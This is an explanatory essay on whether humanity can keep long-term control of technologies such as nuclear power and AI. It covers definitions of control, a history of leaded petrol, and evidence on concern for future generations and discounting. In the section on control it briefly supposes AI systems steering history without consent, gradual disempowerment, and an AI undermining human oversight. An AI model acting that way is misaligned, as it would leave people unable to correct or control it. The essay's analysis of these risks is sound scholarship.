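# Can humanity keep long-term control of transformative technologies, given its record on decisions about the future?

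## The argument and the terms it uses

Nuclear fission, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI) are the usual examples of technologies whose effects can outlast the people who build them. Reactor waste stays dangerous for thousands of years, and an engineered microbe may be impossible to recall once it has spread. Physicists, historians and economists have disagreed for decades about whether humanity can keep such technologies under control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and this section uses the term in that sense.

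One way to approach the question is to look at how people have handled decisions about the future so far. A pessimistic argument from that record runs as follows:

1. People care about the future, including the part they will not live to see.
2. Societies nevertheless act poorly on long-term concerns.
3. Science and engineering institutions (the bodies, professions, standards and review procedures that produce, check and apply technical knowledge) have managed such concerns better.
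4. Disruptive technologies may overwhelm those institutions.
5. So long-term human control of transformative technologies is in doubt.

The first premise rules out indifference as the explanation for neglect of the future. The second and third distinguish general politics, which has a poor record, from technical institutions, which have a better one, so much of the hope for control depends on technical institutions. Premise 4 casts doubt on that basis for hope.

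This falls short of a proof because it leaves out the assumption that nothing else would take over the work, and AI itself might. *On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay on how far people choose the course of history, describes AI systems that improve human foresight and coordination, and others that end up steering history without human consent. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some of the hardest decisions would arise before any trustworthy superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was there to help.

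### Where the premises come from

The five-step argument is a reconstruction from writers who mostly defended one or two of its parts. Premise 4 is the oldest. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote about it in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), while he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He argued that faster machines had until then done little to shorten the time that large undertakings took, because human reaction times and habits fix most time scales. The machines had instead enlarged the territory that each undertaking affected, and ever larger political units had absorbed the strain. By 1955 the effects were reaching the size of the earth, which left no room to expand. Von Neumann concluded that the new technology was in "total conflict" with existing geographical and political units.

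Recent versions of the premise are about time more than space. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, while people think and institutions act at roughly the same pace as before. They compare this to reliving the period from 1925 to 2025 in a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies the idea to governments, which would have much less time to adapt if AI systems that do AI research set off runaway growth in capability.

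Premise 2 has many supporters. Scientific American describes the political process as designed mainly for choices about people alive now and poorly equipped for long-term problems. *On the emergence of history's reins* distinguishes by scale, arguing that people steer events well at small and medium scales, as when they put up buildings or run mass vaccination campaigns, and badly at the largest. It attributes the poor steering to limited understanding, low priority and trouble coordinating. Only low priority comes close to short-termism, the habit of giving near-term results more weight than the decision-makers' own stated values justify.

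Platt's *What We Must Do*, an early relative of premise 3, calls for mobilising scientists against the crises of peacetime, on the model of the antisubmarine and atomic research of the 1940s. It expresses a hope about what technical institutions could do, but does not survey what they had done. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, an essay by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), comes closest to making the whole argument. Nielsen grants that humans have dealt "surprisingly well" with the problems that science and technology create, and would leave the worry to later generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon. But premise 3 credits a particular set of institutions rather than humans in general, as Nielsen does, which is a stronger claim and needs its own evidence. The argument must also rule out a rival explanation. Robert de Neufville, in an essay quoted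 in the review *How Should Humanity Steer the Future?*, suggests that the technical challenges may simply be easy compared with using collective power wisely.

Premise 1 is usually assumed without argument. *On the emergence of history's reins* claims only that humanity has "nonzero preferences about the long-term", but the argument depends a good deal on how strong those preferences are.

### The terms

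A **transformative technology** can change how whole societies live, produce or fight. Nuclear fission qualifies for its effect on warfare alone. The polygraph is a borderline case because it was widely used but hardly changed how people lived or worked. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a 1983 estimate by the US Office of Technology Assessment that American employers outside the federal government gave more than a million polygraph tests a year.

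In *Planet in Peril*, the historian Michael Bess (2022) focuses on a narrower group of technologies: fossil fuels, nuclear technology, synthetic biology and AI. He chooses them because all four endanger human survival and can grow exponentially without control. Including danger in the definition of a transformative technology would assume part of what the argument has to show. In the wider sense, printing and penicillin are also transformative, and their histories are part of the record.

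A **disruptive technology** changes conditions faster than people planned for when they built the institutions that manage it, or in ways they didn't plan for. (In business writing, the term more often means a cheap newcomer that pushes out established firms.) In a text for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, David Rejeski lists what public bodies tend to assume: change is fairly predictable, problems fit into departments, side effects stay small, feedback damps disturbances, and the surroundings change no faster than the organisation does. A technology is disruptive for a public body if it breaks one of these assumptions.

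Nuclear weapons are a clear example of a transformative technology, and a lecture from Harvard's Belfer Center describes them that way. Von Neumann feared that even minor inventions in the field could decide a war before anyone had time to devise a countermeasure. Fossil fuels are harder to classify. Their use grew over two centuries, slowly enough for an attentive agency to follow, but the side effects were large and no single department was responsible for them.

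The term is relative to an institution. Premise 4 has to mean that institutions which coped with earlier hazards will not adapt in time to certain identifiable technologies. If it meant only that technologies too fast for an institution are too fast for it, it would be true but uninformative. Supporting the premise therefore takes evidence about both the technologies and the institutions.

A **future-oriented decision** is one whose main costs or benefits fall decades or more later, often on people who had no say in it. Choosing where to store nuclear waste is an example. Pacific Standard's *Thinking Ahead*, an article on work by the economists Lawrence Summers and Richard Zeckhauser, groups it with climate change and government science funding. Science funding is a borderline case because a grant pays salaries and trains students immediately, whatever the research later produces.

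An **institution** is a lasting set of rules and roles that keeps working when the people in it change. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, whoever is in charge. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that this rule helped to delay a key meeting on a COVID vaccine until almost a month after the trial results. The rigidity that lets an institution keep its commitments can also make it slow. A voluntary moratorium on a line of research is a borderline case because scientists agree on a rule and follow it, but no body exists to maintain it once they move on.

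"Long-term" can mean decades, centuries or millennia. Over decades, some of the people who made a decision are still around to correct it, but organisations rarely plan more than a decade ahead, as Robin Hanson (2014) observes in *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much*. Over centuries, institutions have to pass on the knowledge, and they need a reasonably orderly society to do it. The physicist Alvin Weinberg called nuclear energy a Faustian bargain for this reason, writing in *Nuclear energy* that it demands an unprecedented degree of expertise, attention to detail and social stability. Almost no state has lasted for millennia. There is less evidence about longer periods, and no modern technical institution has yet looked after anything for a thousand years.

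### Reasoning from a record

Premises 2 and 3 are about the past and the conclusion is about the future, so the argument is an induction from how some cases turned out to how later ones will. It works only if the past cases are a fair sample and the new cases resemble them in whatever caused the past outcomes.

A fair sample of past decisions is hard to get. Historians write about disasters and famous rescues, but rarely about dangers that engineers removed in routine reviews. A catastrophe that ended civilisation would have left nobody to study it, so every available record comes from a world that survived. People can also disagree about whether a single case counts as a success or a failure. In *Elites and AI Stated Opinions*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one speaker offers nuclear technology as a warning because it arose in wartime, and a reply points out that the nuclear record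 has so far been reasonably good.

Even a very large sample of past decisions may not resemble the decisions ahead. Stanford Magazine's *Wisdom Gap* makes this point about nuclear weapons. For 99.9 percent of human existence, people could try something, see it go wrong and change course, and no mistake threatened the species. That experience supports trial and error, but it is no longer a guide once a single error can do irreparable damage.

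Von Neumann's essay has the same difficulty. In its closing lines, which Nielsen quotes, the most hopeful answer is that the species has faced similar tests before and "seems to have a congenital ability to come through". But von Neumann also says that earlier generations had room to expand into, and that this room was gone. His hope therefore relies on past cases that differ from the new one in the respect he identifies as decisive.

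A forecaster who wants to use the record must therefore choose a **reference class**, a set of past cases that the new one belongs to. Suppose the question is whether states will hold back a very powerful AI system until someone has shown it to be safe. One reasonable class is political changes that once looked utopian. *Planet in Peril* mentions legal equality for women and the union of European states that had fought for centuries, and concludes that the historical track record suggests concerted action could overcome the great planetary dangers. Another reasonable class is powerful technologies that rivals raced to acquire. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) judges from the track record that "we shouldn't bank on" restraint over AI. The two statements are compatible, since the first is about a century of patient cooperation and the second is about holding back while a competitor may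 not. But the AI question fits both classes, and they give opposite forecasts.

Choosing the right reference class takes judgment, because there is no formula for it. The sensible test is whether the members of the class share the features that plausibly drove the results, such as how much time people had, how many parties had to agree, and whether people could recover from a first mistake.

Irreversibility also affects how to judge a success rate. Suppose institutions have a 99 percent chance of dealing successfully with each grave hazard, independently of the others. Their chance of getting through 100 such hazards without a failure is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. A 99 percent success rate is superb when societies can repair the damage and learn from it, but it is a poor basis for confidence over centuries when one failure is final.

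### What depends on each premise

If premise 1 is false and people care little about the distant future, poor long-term results would not be a failure of control, because societies would be getting roughly what their members want. There would still be a moral complaint about what the living owe to those who come later, but better institutions would not answer it. According to a passage in *How Best Help Distant Future?*, economists often infer from daily behaviour that people attend mostly to the next few years, and think an observer should respect that.

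If premise 2 is false, and societies handle long-term concerns tolerably well, control would not depend on technical institutions alone, because legislatures, courts and voters could step in where experts fell behind. The conclusion might still be true, but supporting it would require a reason to think that disruptive technologies overwhelm those bodies too.

If premise 3 fails because technical institutions have done no better than the rest, doubt about long-term control was justified even before any disruptive technology. It is also possible that the results were good but others deserve most of the credit. Issues in Science and Technology takes this view of 1970s biotechnology, where it counts the biologists' self-policing as a small part of a much larger process of negotiation with people outside science. The article is far more critical of nuclear secrecy, which it considers bureaucratic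 overreach, and of the polygraph, which it considers an unreliable technology that spread unchecked. It concludes from all three cases that self-policing by experts is never enough and that the wider public has to take part. On that reading, fast technologies threaten public oversight most. Public hearings can take months, so premise 4 might apply more strongly to them than to expert review.

The argument needs premise 4 because, without it, institutions that coped with the old hazards could be expected to cope with the new ones. The premise could be false because technologies arrive more slowly than forecasters expect, or because institutions speed up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends helping institutions speed up, with emergency plans for extreme scenarios and the safe use of AI systems in government. The premise could also be true for some technologies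 and false for others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest acceleration in fields that advance by reasoning and simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less in drug development, where slow and expensive experiments limit progress. A medicines regulator might then have years to adapt to as much change as a software regulator faces in months.

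## What it means for humanity to be in control

The short definition of control used so far leaves out two conditions. For Chin and colleagues, success has to come from action rather than chance, so a lottery winner didn't control the win. The goal must also not be something that would happen anyway. Humanity doesn't control the sunrise, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does. Which goals are attainable changes over time. A moon landing was out of reach for most of history but was a sensible goal by the mid-twentieth century.

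This definition of control is about getting what one wants, whereas most writing on AI treats loss of control as a failure to constrain a machine. People can therefore lose control without any machine gaining it, for example if AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts.

Chin and his co-authors let whoever sets the goal decide what "plausibly" and "reliably" mean. This is practical because a power station and a school need different standards, but it also means an institution can count as being in control by setting low standards.

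### The four requirements

Anyone in control must be able to set goals and change them. A driver who finds the road to the airport closed can take another route, book a later flight or cancel the trip, but will miss the flight and lose the holiday by refusing to leave the planned route. A deadlocked parliament cannot set a goal on the question that divides it.

Control also requires a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening that repeats until the goal is reached. Each part can fail while the others work. Sensing failed on Air France Flight 447 when ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after a failure in deciding. Engineers had correctly identified the danger that its seals would fail in the cold, but NASA managers under schedule pressure launched anyway. Intervention can fail even when a doctor diagnoses an infection and prescribes the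 right antibiotic, if the drug arrives too late to save the patient.

The next requirement is **requisite variety**, an idea from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby that means having enough capacity to meet whatever disturbances the surroundings produce. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may be too weak for a blizzard, and a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is useless however strong the heater is. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. For example, a powerful heater set never to run at full power has capacity that goes unused. Democracies also need the capacity to respond often enough, since voters can't correct a bad government if elections are too far apart.

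Finally, the goals of the parts need enough **alignment** with the goals of the whole that pursuing one helps achieve the other. A delivery company needs drivers who want to arrive on time, but their hobbies don't matter. Alignment can conflict with variety. If the company dictated every turn, its drivers would obey but couldn't get around a closed road. Keeping control of a higher goal may therefore require giving up some control lower down, which the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls the control paradox.

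Chin and colleagues express the result as a function f(g, s), where g is a goal and s is the system of people, rules and machines that pursues it. The value is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. An entity controls a goal if at least one system available to it gives f(g, s) = yes. It can control a goal without controlling every part of it, as a shepherd with a dog moves a flock without directing each sheep. On this account, control is never absolute, because no system can handle every possible disturbance, so the value can be "yes" even if the attempt ultimately fails.

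### Humanity as a whole

Humanity does not fit this scheme well. It has no single seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop. Its goals emerge from billions of people interacting through culture, markets and competition between ideas. Chin and colleagues still think humanity can be in control, because a group can pursue a goal without a central authority, as mathematicians do when they produce mathematics.

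They find partial versions of all four requirements at this scale. The United Nations has set development goals on humanity's behalf. In one example of a complete loop, scientists detected the thinning of the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer is slowly recovering. Humanity's variety has come from its many peoples and institutions, which fail for unrelated reasons. That source of resilience may be shrinking, since by one estimate three companies supplied 88 percent of the market for business access to large language models in late 2025. Alignment is the hardest of the four to judge, because no one chose the overall goals that the parts are supposed to serve.

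When a group has never stated a goal, Chin and his co-authors infer one from its behaviour. Applied carelessly to humanity, this method would make control true by definition, because one could conclude from any outcome that humanity wanted it. A claim that humanity controls something therefore needs evidence of the goal independent of the result, such as a treaty, a law or what people say when asked.

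### Devices, their spread, and the future

"Control of a technology" can mean control of a device, of how widely people adopt the technology and what they use it for, or of the future it helps bring about. People can lose any one of these kinds of control while keeping another.

In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before impact, failed to classify her correctly or predict her path, and killed her. This was a loss of control over a device, but the public could still decide whether such cars belonged on the road.

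People can fail to control how a technology's effects spread even when every device works as intended. The lead that oil companies added to petrol did what its inventors wanted in millions of engines, but health officials could do almost nothing about where it went after it left the exhaust.

Humanity could also control the devices and their spread and still lose control of its future. Hospitals, tax offices and newspapers might each hand one task after another to AI systems that are licensed, tested and obedient. Each decision may be reasonable, but Chin and colleagues worry that together such decisions could leave people unable to change direction. Other researchers call this gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence without a sudden takeover.

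Conversely, people might keep control of what they care about without controlling every AI system directly. But Chin and his co-authors accept that if an AI system could completely undermine human oversight, no amount of control over human institutions would preserve people's ability to achieve their goals. Keeping control of the future would then require keeping control of that system.

### Leaded petrol, 1922 to 2021

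Leaded petrol is a useful test of the four requirements because its history as a road fuel is complete. In 1922 Thomas Midgley and co-workers at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which allowed more powerful cars. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

*A 'Gift of God'?*, by Rosner and Markowitz, uses letters from the time to show that warnings about leaded gasoline came before its first sale. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger in the air of busy streets. An assistant surgeon general proposed experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and recommended relying on data from industry.

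Alignment failed at this stage because the people looking for danger came to depend on companies that stood to lose if they found any. General Motors paid for an investigation by the US Bureau of Mines and gained more control over it with each contract. In September 1923 the bureau was fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 it had to submit manuscripts to the company for comment. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and DuPont had just created to market the additive, asked for a right of approval and got it.

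Governments and manufacturers did respond to visible harm. In October 1924, five of the 49 workers in the lead-processing plant at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died and 35 others fell seriously ill. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol, and in 1925 manufacturers halted production for more than nine months.

Slow harm was harder to rule out. The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which examined 252 men and found no clear symptoms of poisoning among the drivers and garage workers who had been around leaded petrol for about two years. In January 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban if proper regulations controlled distribution and use. But the committee knew its evidence was weak. It warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to keep investigating.

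Sensing failed here only partly because of industry's influence. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018), nobody could measure small enough amounts of lead before the 1940s to understand the additive's effects on health and the environment. Even a fully independent committee might therefore have missed the danger. In April 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be almost everywhere before the public and the government noticed. Mielke dates its near-universal use to 1950.

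When better instruments became available, the geochemist Clair Patterson used them to document how much lead had built up in the environment and in people. The remaining failures were of capacity and of the ability to reset goals. Bridbord and Hanson (2009) recall in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* that before 1970 no federal agency had a clear mandate to protect the public from environmental hazards. The lead industry was also the main funder of research on lead and health, and most published studies favoured the industry. Patterson's findings were a reason to reopen the 1926 decision, but no office was responsible for doing so.

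The United States regained control piece by piece. Congress supplied the capacity to act through the Clean Air Act of 1970, which the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could enforce. Bridbord and Hanson, young EPA employees at the time, drafted the first federal health rule on lead in petrol. To repair the country's ability to detect harm, the agency asked scientists seven questions, including how dangerous lead dust was to children. It declined to rely on a National Research Council report because several contributors had ties to the oil and lead industries. An environmental group sued to force a decision, and a court gave the agency 30 days to make one.

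The December 1973 rule aimed to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65 percent by 1980. The government was still divided, and the federal health department opposed the rule, partly because many specialists feared it would draw attention and money away from lead paint. Three appeals judges set the rule aside in January 1975, but the full court upheld it in March 1976, more than 53 years after Clark's letter.

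Luck played a part in the removal of lead from petrol. Carmakers needed catalytic converters to meet limits on other exhaust gases, and lead destroys the converters, so new cars required unleaded fuel anyway. Mielke treats this as the reason lead was removed, while Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, give equal weight to the discovery that it was poisoning children. Bridbord and Hanson argue that the health rule mattered because it also covered fuel for older cars. They are judging their own work, but the point is sound, because without the rule those cars could have gone on burning heavily leaded petrol for years.

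National blood surveys then provided feedback on whether the intervention had worked. The share of American children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98 percent between the late 1970s and the period from 1999 to 2002, though some of this fall came from reductions in other sources of lead, such as food and paint. The surveys also showed how completely sensing had failed. Nearly every American child had once been above that level, so researchers had no group with low blood lead for comparison and could not have identified the harm that such amounts do.

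Other countries took much longer. In New Zealand, according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, the additive maker Octel ran newspaper advertisements linking unleaded petrol to cancer, and in late 1994 the energy minister began to waver over the phase-out. Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* reports that 117 countries still used leaded petrol less than 20 years before it disappeared. A partnership of governments, the oil industry and civil society, which the UN Environment Programme hosted from 2002, eventually got the parties to end its use. Algeria used up the last stocks in July 2021, UNEP (2021) announced the following month.

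Angrand and colleagues find that blood lead fell as lead was removed from petrol in every country they examined, though not continuously. In Mumbai it stayed roughly constant for a decade while the lead content of petrol halved, because drivers burned about twice as much petrol. In UN News' *End of leaded fuel use a 'milestone for multilateralism'*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres says that ending the use of leaded petrol will prevent more than a million premature deaths a year. Some small aircraft and racing cars still burn leaded fuel, and lead from old exhaust remains in city soil. People regained control of the use of lead on the roads, but they could not undo all of the damage.

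Chin and colleagues suggest that humanity's slowness in setting goals may be an advantage, because it leaves time to check whether a new goal is good. With leaded petrol, slowness prolonged an existing mistake. The harm was terrible, but humanity could recover because emissions stopped when sales stopped and each country could act alone. People would not have had half a century to correct a technology that copied itself or did its worst damage at the start.

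### The objection that control is an illusion

Some writers reply that humanity cannot lose control because it never had any. In *You Want the Future?*, Brad Allenby, an engineer at Arizona State University, calls it a "hubristic illusion" to think that anyone can control or design the future, or that people and their institutions can even perceive the present properly. He accepts that humans have changed the chemistry of the air and the oceans and altered almost every ecosystem on the planet, but he thinks people have mistaken this enormous effect for control. He recommends resilience, agility and "muddling through", with constant adjustment as new observations come in.

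The usual answer is that control comes in degrees. The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, lists several dimensions along which it can vary:

- whether a thing follows one's values or instructions
- how well one understands it
- whether one can monitor it
- how precisely and how often one can intervene
- whether one can change it or stop it

Control can also be direct, like a driver steering a car, or indirect, like a passenger instructing a chauffeur. And it can be more or less robust, depending on how bad conditions have to get before it fails. American control of leaded petrol varied in these ways. In the 1930s nobody could monitor low levels of lead. By the 1960s Patterson could, but no federal agency had the authority to intervene. By 1976 the government could do both. If we call control an illusion throughout this period, we can't describe that improvement.

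Chin and colleagues make a related reply to two social theorists, Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can only disturb a social system and never command it. They argue that the theorists' alternative, observing how the system works and shaping the conditions around it, is very close to indirect control. Muddling through is also close to it, because constantly adjusting to new observations involves a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.

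Allenby is still right that nobody can control what the world of 2500 will look like in detail, because a detailed design for it is not plausibly attainable. Keeping the ability to notice and correct mistakes is a more modest goal, and the history of lead suggests that people can sometimes achieve it. If control comes in degrees, though, "Is humanity in control?" has no yes-or-no answer until someone specifies the goal and how reliably people have to achieve it.

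### Why more control is not always better

Nyholm argues that humanity should not always want more control. Sometimes the problem is practical. If a self-driving car obeyed every spoken order, a passenger could make it stop suddenly in the middle of a motorway, an example he takes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. More often the problem is moral and depends on who is controlling whom. Many philosophers value self-control for its own sake, as part of virtue or personal autonomy. But control over another adult, of which slavery is the extreme case, is usually bad in itself, even if the person in charge means well.

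When humanity steers its own future, it exercises both self-control and control over others. It looks like self-control if we treat humanity as a single agent, but some people are always setting limits for others, including people who are not yet born and have no say. A generation that could fix the goals of everyone after it would have extraordinary control over the future. Its descendants would be in lock-in, a state they could not realistically change, and could no longer set their own goals.

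## Whether people care about the future

The first premise of the argument is that people care about the future. Psychologists have tested this mainly by asking Americans whether they care, and economists by watching what people do when caring costs them money.

### What people tell researchers

*Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2026) reports two online surveys of about 500 US adults each, using quotas to match the population in age, gender, race and politics. In one survey, respondents saw a list of the present generation and the next 50, each covering 25 years, and decided how much moral concern each deserved. On average, concern ran out after 28 generations, or about 700 years. Respondents also thought collective decisions should take account of the next 17 generations, and legislation the next 16.

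In the other survey, people guessed what the average American would answer, and they guessed too low on all three questions. They put the limit of moral concern at 21 generations and both policy horizons at 13. The gaps were fairly small, at 0.35, 0.25 and 0.24 standard deviations (d). Psychologists call this pattern pluralistic ignorance, in which people hold a common view but wrongly believe it is rare. Two of the researchers suggest in The Conversation (2026) that concern for distant generations seldom comes up in everyday talk or the media, so people may not find out that others share it.

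The misjudgement is much larger for specific policies. Law, Gittle and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations*, asked a national sample of 1,000 people whether they supported 20 measures, such as a tool for Congress to assess the long-term effects of legislation. Support ranged from 70 to 87 percent. A second sample of 1,000 underestimated that support by 28 to 46 percentage points (d = 0.93 to 1.70), and both Democrats and Republicans underestimated it. In a further experiment, people who saw the true figures became more supportive.

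These levels of support probably overstate how much people care about the future. The researchers had picked the 20 most popular of 50 proposals from a pilot study, and none of the descriptions mentioned cost. Some of the measures, such as more accessible polling places, would also help people alive today.

The number of generations people name also shifts easily, so it does not reflect a settled commitment. *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 3,876 Americans. Respondents, who could type any number, said that collective decisions should consider about ten generations rather than 17. Some participants also spent a few minutes on an exercise in which they imagined clearing broken glass from a path before a child came along, then read and wrote about duties to future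 people. Their concern extended 1,000 years ahead, compared with 250 years for people who had not done the exercise.

Concern for the distant future is also weaker than concern for the living. When Law and colleagues gave people a limited amount of concern to divide, more than half went to the present generation. Even without a limit, most people put everyone after the seventh generation at the very edge of their concern. *Moral Future-Thinking* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports the same bias towards the present in five studies with 1,652 participants.

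A minority, about 20 percent of respondents in the 2025 studies, cared a great deal about future people however far away they were. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *The case for longtermism*, put the share at about 25 percent across 4,451 participants and found that this group supported climate policy more strongly than others did.

People may judge their neighbours correctly but exaggerate their own concern, because expressing concern sounds good and requires nothing of them. The surveys do not rule this out, since it would produce the same gap between what people report about themselves and what they expect of others.

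### Discounting

Economists express how much the future counts with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they reduce a future cost or benefit to compare it with a present one. If a cost F falls t years from now and the yearly rate is r, its present value is

PV = F / (1 + r)^t

Suppose a leak from a waste store will cause $1 million of damage in 100 years. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that damage is worth about $7,600 today, which is $1 million divided by 1.05^100, or about 131.5. A government using that rate would refuse to spend $10,000 now to prevent the damage. At 2 percent, the same damage is worth about $138,000 today, roughly 18 times as much.

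| Yearly rate | Divisor after 100 years | Value today of $1 million in damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 | $370,000 |
| 2% | 7.2 | $138,000 |
| 3% | 19.2 | $52,000 |
| 5% | 131.5 | $7,600 |

Critics sometimes overstate the effect of discounting. Robin Hanson's *How Best Help Distant Future?* quotes an article by Charles Mann, which repeats a calculation that at a 5 percent discount rate, the earth's entire output 200 years from now is worth a few hundred thousand dollars today. But discounting at that rate for 200 years divides a value by about 17,300. An output of $100 trillion, less than the world now produces in a year, would therefore be worth nearly $6 billion today, which is still less than some single construction projects cost.

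A high discount rate looks like contempt for future people, but it can have two quite different sources. The Ramsey rule, named after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, separates them:

r = δ + ηg

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, which discounts a benefit simply because it comes later. The second term discounts it because later people may be richer. In this term, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people grow richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much.

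Only δ gives people less weight because of when they live. With δ at zero, η at 1 and growth of 1.6 percent, the discount rate is 1.6 percent and the million dollars of damage is worth about $204,000 today. Someone could accept that figure and still care as much about people in the next century as about people now.

The wealth argument depends on later people being richer. After a catastrophe that made each generation poorer than the last, g would be negative, and harm to later people would count for more. Uncertainty about growth also lowers the appropriate discount rate, because a prudent planner saves more in case growth is low.

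Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (*Discounting disentangled*, 2018) asked economists and other scholars who had published on discounting what discount rate they would recommend for public projects with effects over more than a century. The 185 who gave figures in 2014 recommended a median of 2 percent and a mean of 2.27 percent. Over three-quarters found 2 percent acceptable, and 92 percent were comfortable with some rate between 1 and 3 percent. Half would not go above 3.5 percent, so the 5 percent in the example is higher than most would accept.

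This was closer agreement than the public disputes over climate policy had suggested. Nicholas Stern's review for the British government had used a discount rate of 1.4 percent, while the economist William Nordhaus favoured 4.5 percent. For the leaking waste store, those rates give present values of about $249,000 and $12,300.

Drupp and colleagues found that the experts' most common answer on pure time preference was zero, but the median was 0.5 percent and the mean 1.1 percent. At 0.5 percent a year, the welfare of someone living a century from now counts for about 61 percent as much as that of someone alive today. After 700 years, the point at which the average American stopped caring, it counts for about 3 percent. The experts were advising on what governments should do, so their answers don't measure how much the public cares.

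### A game in which one group can ruin the next

To see what people do when concern for successors costs them something, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, devised the intergenerational goods game and ran it online with US residents. The rules are simple:

- Five players form a generation and share a pool of 100 units. Each takes between 0 and 20 units and earns a bonus for them, up to $1.
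- If the five take 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next five players. If they take more, it stays empty, and all later generations get no bonus.
- After each generation there is an 80 percent chance that another follows, so a game lasts five generations on average.

A fair share is therefore 10 units each. Generations that keep to it earn a total of 250 units in an average game, while a first generation that takes everything earns 100 and leaves nothing. But a selfish player should always take 20, because later players can't reward or punish earlier ones.

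Most players were not selfish in this sense, since 68 percent took ten units or fewer. Even so, 14 of the 18 games that continued to a second generation had already lost their pool. Two full pools reached the third generation and none reached the fourth.

Probability explains most of this. Suppose 68 percent of people take exactly ten units and the rest take 20. One person taking 20 then pushes a group of five over 50 units, and the chance that five randomly chosen players all take ten is 0.68^5, or about 15 percent. Real groups did slightly better because some players took less than their share, which made up for others who took more.

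The researchers then let each group vote. Every player proposed an amount, and each of the five received the middle amount, the median. With this rule, all 20 pools survived every generation.

Voting helped partly because three restrained players could now overrule two greedy ones. If 68 percent of players are restrained, as before, a group of five has about an 81 percent chance of including at least three of them. Players also became more restrained, with 88 percent now proposing ten units or fewer, which raises that chance to about 99 percent. Hauser and colleagues attribute this change to conditional cooperators, people who will make a sacrifice if others do the same. Under the vote, these players no longer risked being the only ones to hold back.

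To preserve the pools, the vote had to bind everyone. When only three players voted and the other two took what they liked, far fewer pools survived. In simulations based on the players' real decisions, 1.5 percent of pools lasted 15 generations under partial voting, compared with 84 percent under full voting. The result also depended on most players caring about the future, since purely selfish players would have voted to take everything.

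Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, repeated the game with 415 players. The limit was 40 units, but some groups knew only that it lay between 30 and 50, much as nobody knows exactly how much fishing will destroy a fishery. Voting kept the pools going whether or not groups knew the exact limit. Without a vote, many players took the amount that earned them the most, and pools often ran out. Another 316 people joined the experiment but had no decisions to make, because an earlier group had emptied their pool.

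The game is better evidence of how groups turn concern into results than of how much people care about the distant future. Players could sacrifice at most a dollar, and the "future generations" were other online workers alive at the same time. Real future generations may include relatives of the people deciding, and may be richer and have better technology.

### Do people's choices reveal indifference?

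Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they want, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices imply they want. The two can differ widely. Fehr-Duda and Fehr (2016), in *Game human nature*, report that 50 to 90 percent of people in opinion polls typically say they would choose green electricity, but in many countries 1 percent or fewer had signed up for it.

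In *How Best Help Distant Future?*, Hanson concludes that people don't care much about the distant future. If they did, they could save money for it without having to predict what problems their descendants will face. At 5 percent a year, $1,000 would grow to about $17 million in 200 years. Yet Hanson sees far more interest in political campaigns to prevent global warming than in this kind of saving. He also concludes that concern about warming is a cover, perhaps an unconscious one, for other political aims.

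This is a serious argument because people can save without anyone else's agreement, so a failure to coordinate can't explain why they don't. But savers have to trust trustees and governments for two centuries. Hanson accepts this drawback and replies that campaigners have to trust governments too. Money also can't undo some harms, such as the extinction of a species, so people worried about extinction have good reason to prefer prevention. Still, the scarcity of such funds is evidence that few people would make a large private sacrifice for strangers centuries away.

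People often fail to provide for their own future, which makes it harder to tell from their other behaviour whether they care about the future. Fehr-Duda and Fehr cite a 2013 survey in which nearly a third of working Americans had no retirement savings or pension, though presumably they didn't want to be poor in old age. Many people are simply impatient when they could have something now. They prefer $10 today to $11 tomorrow, but they also prefer $11 in 101 days to $10 in 100 days.

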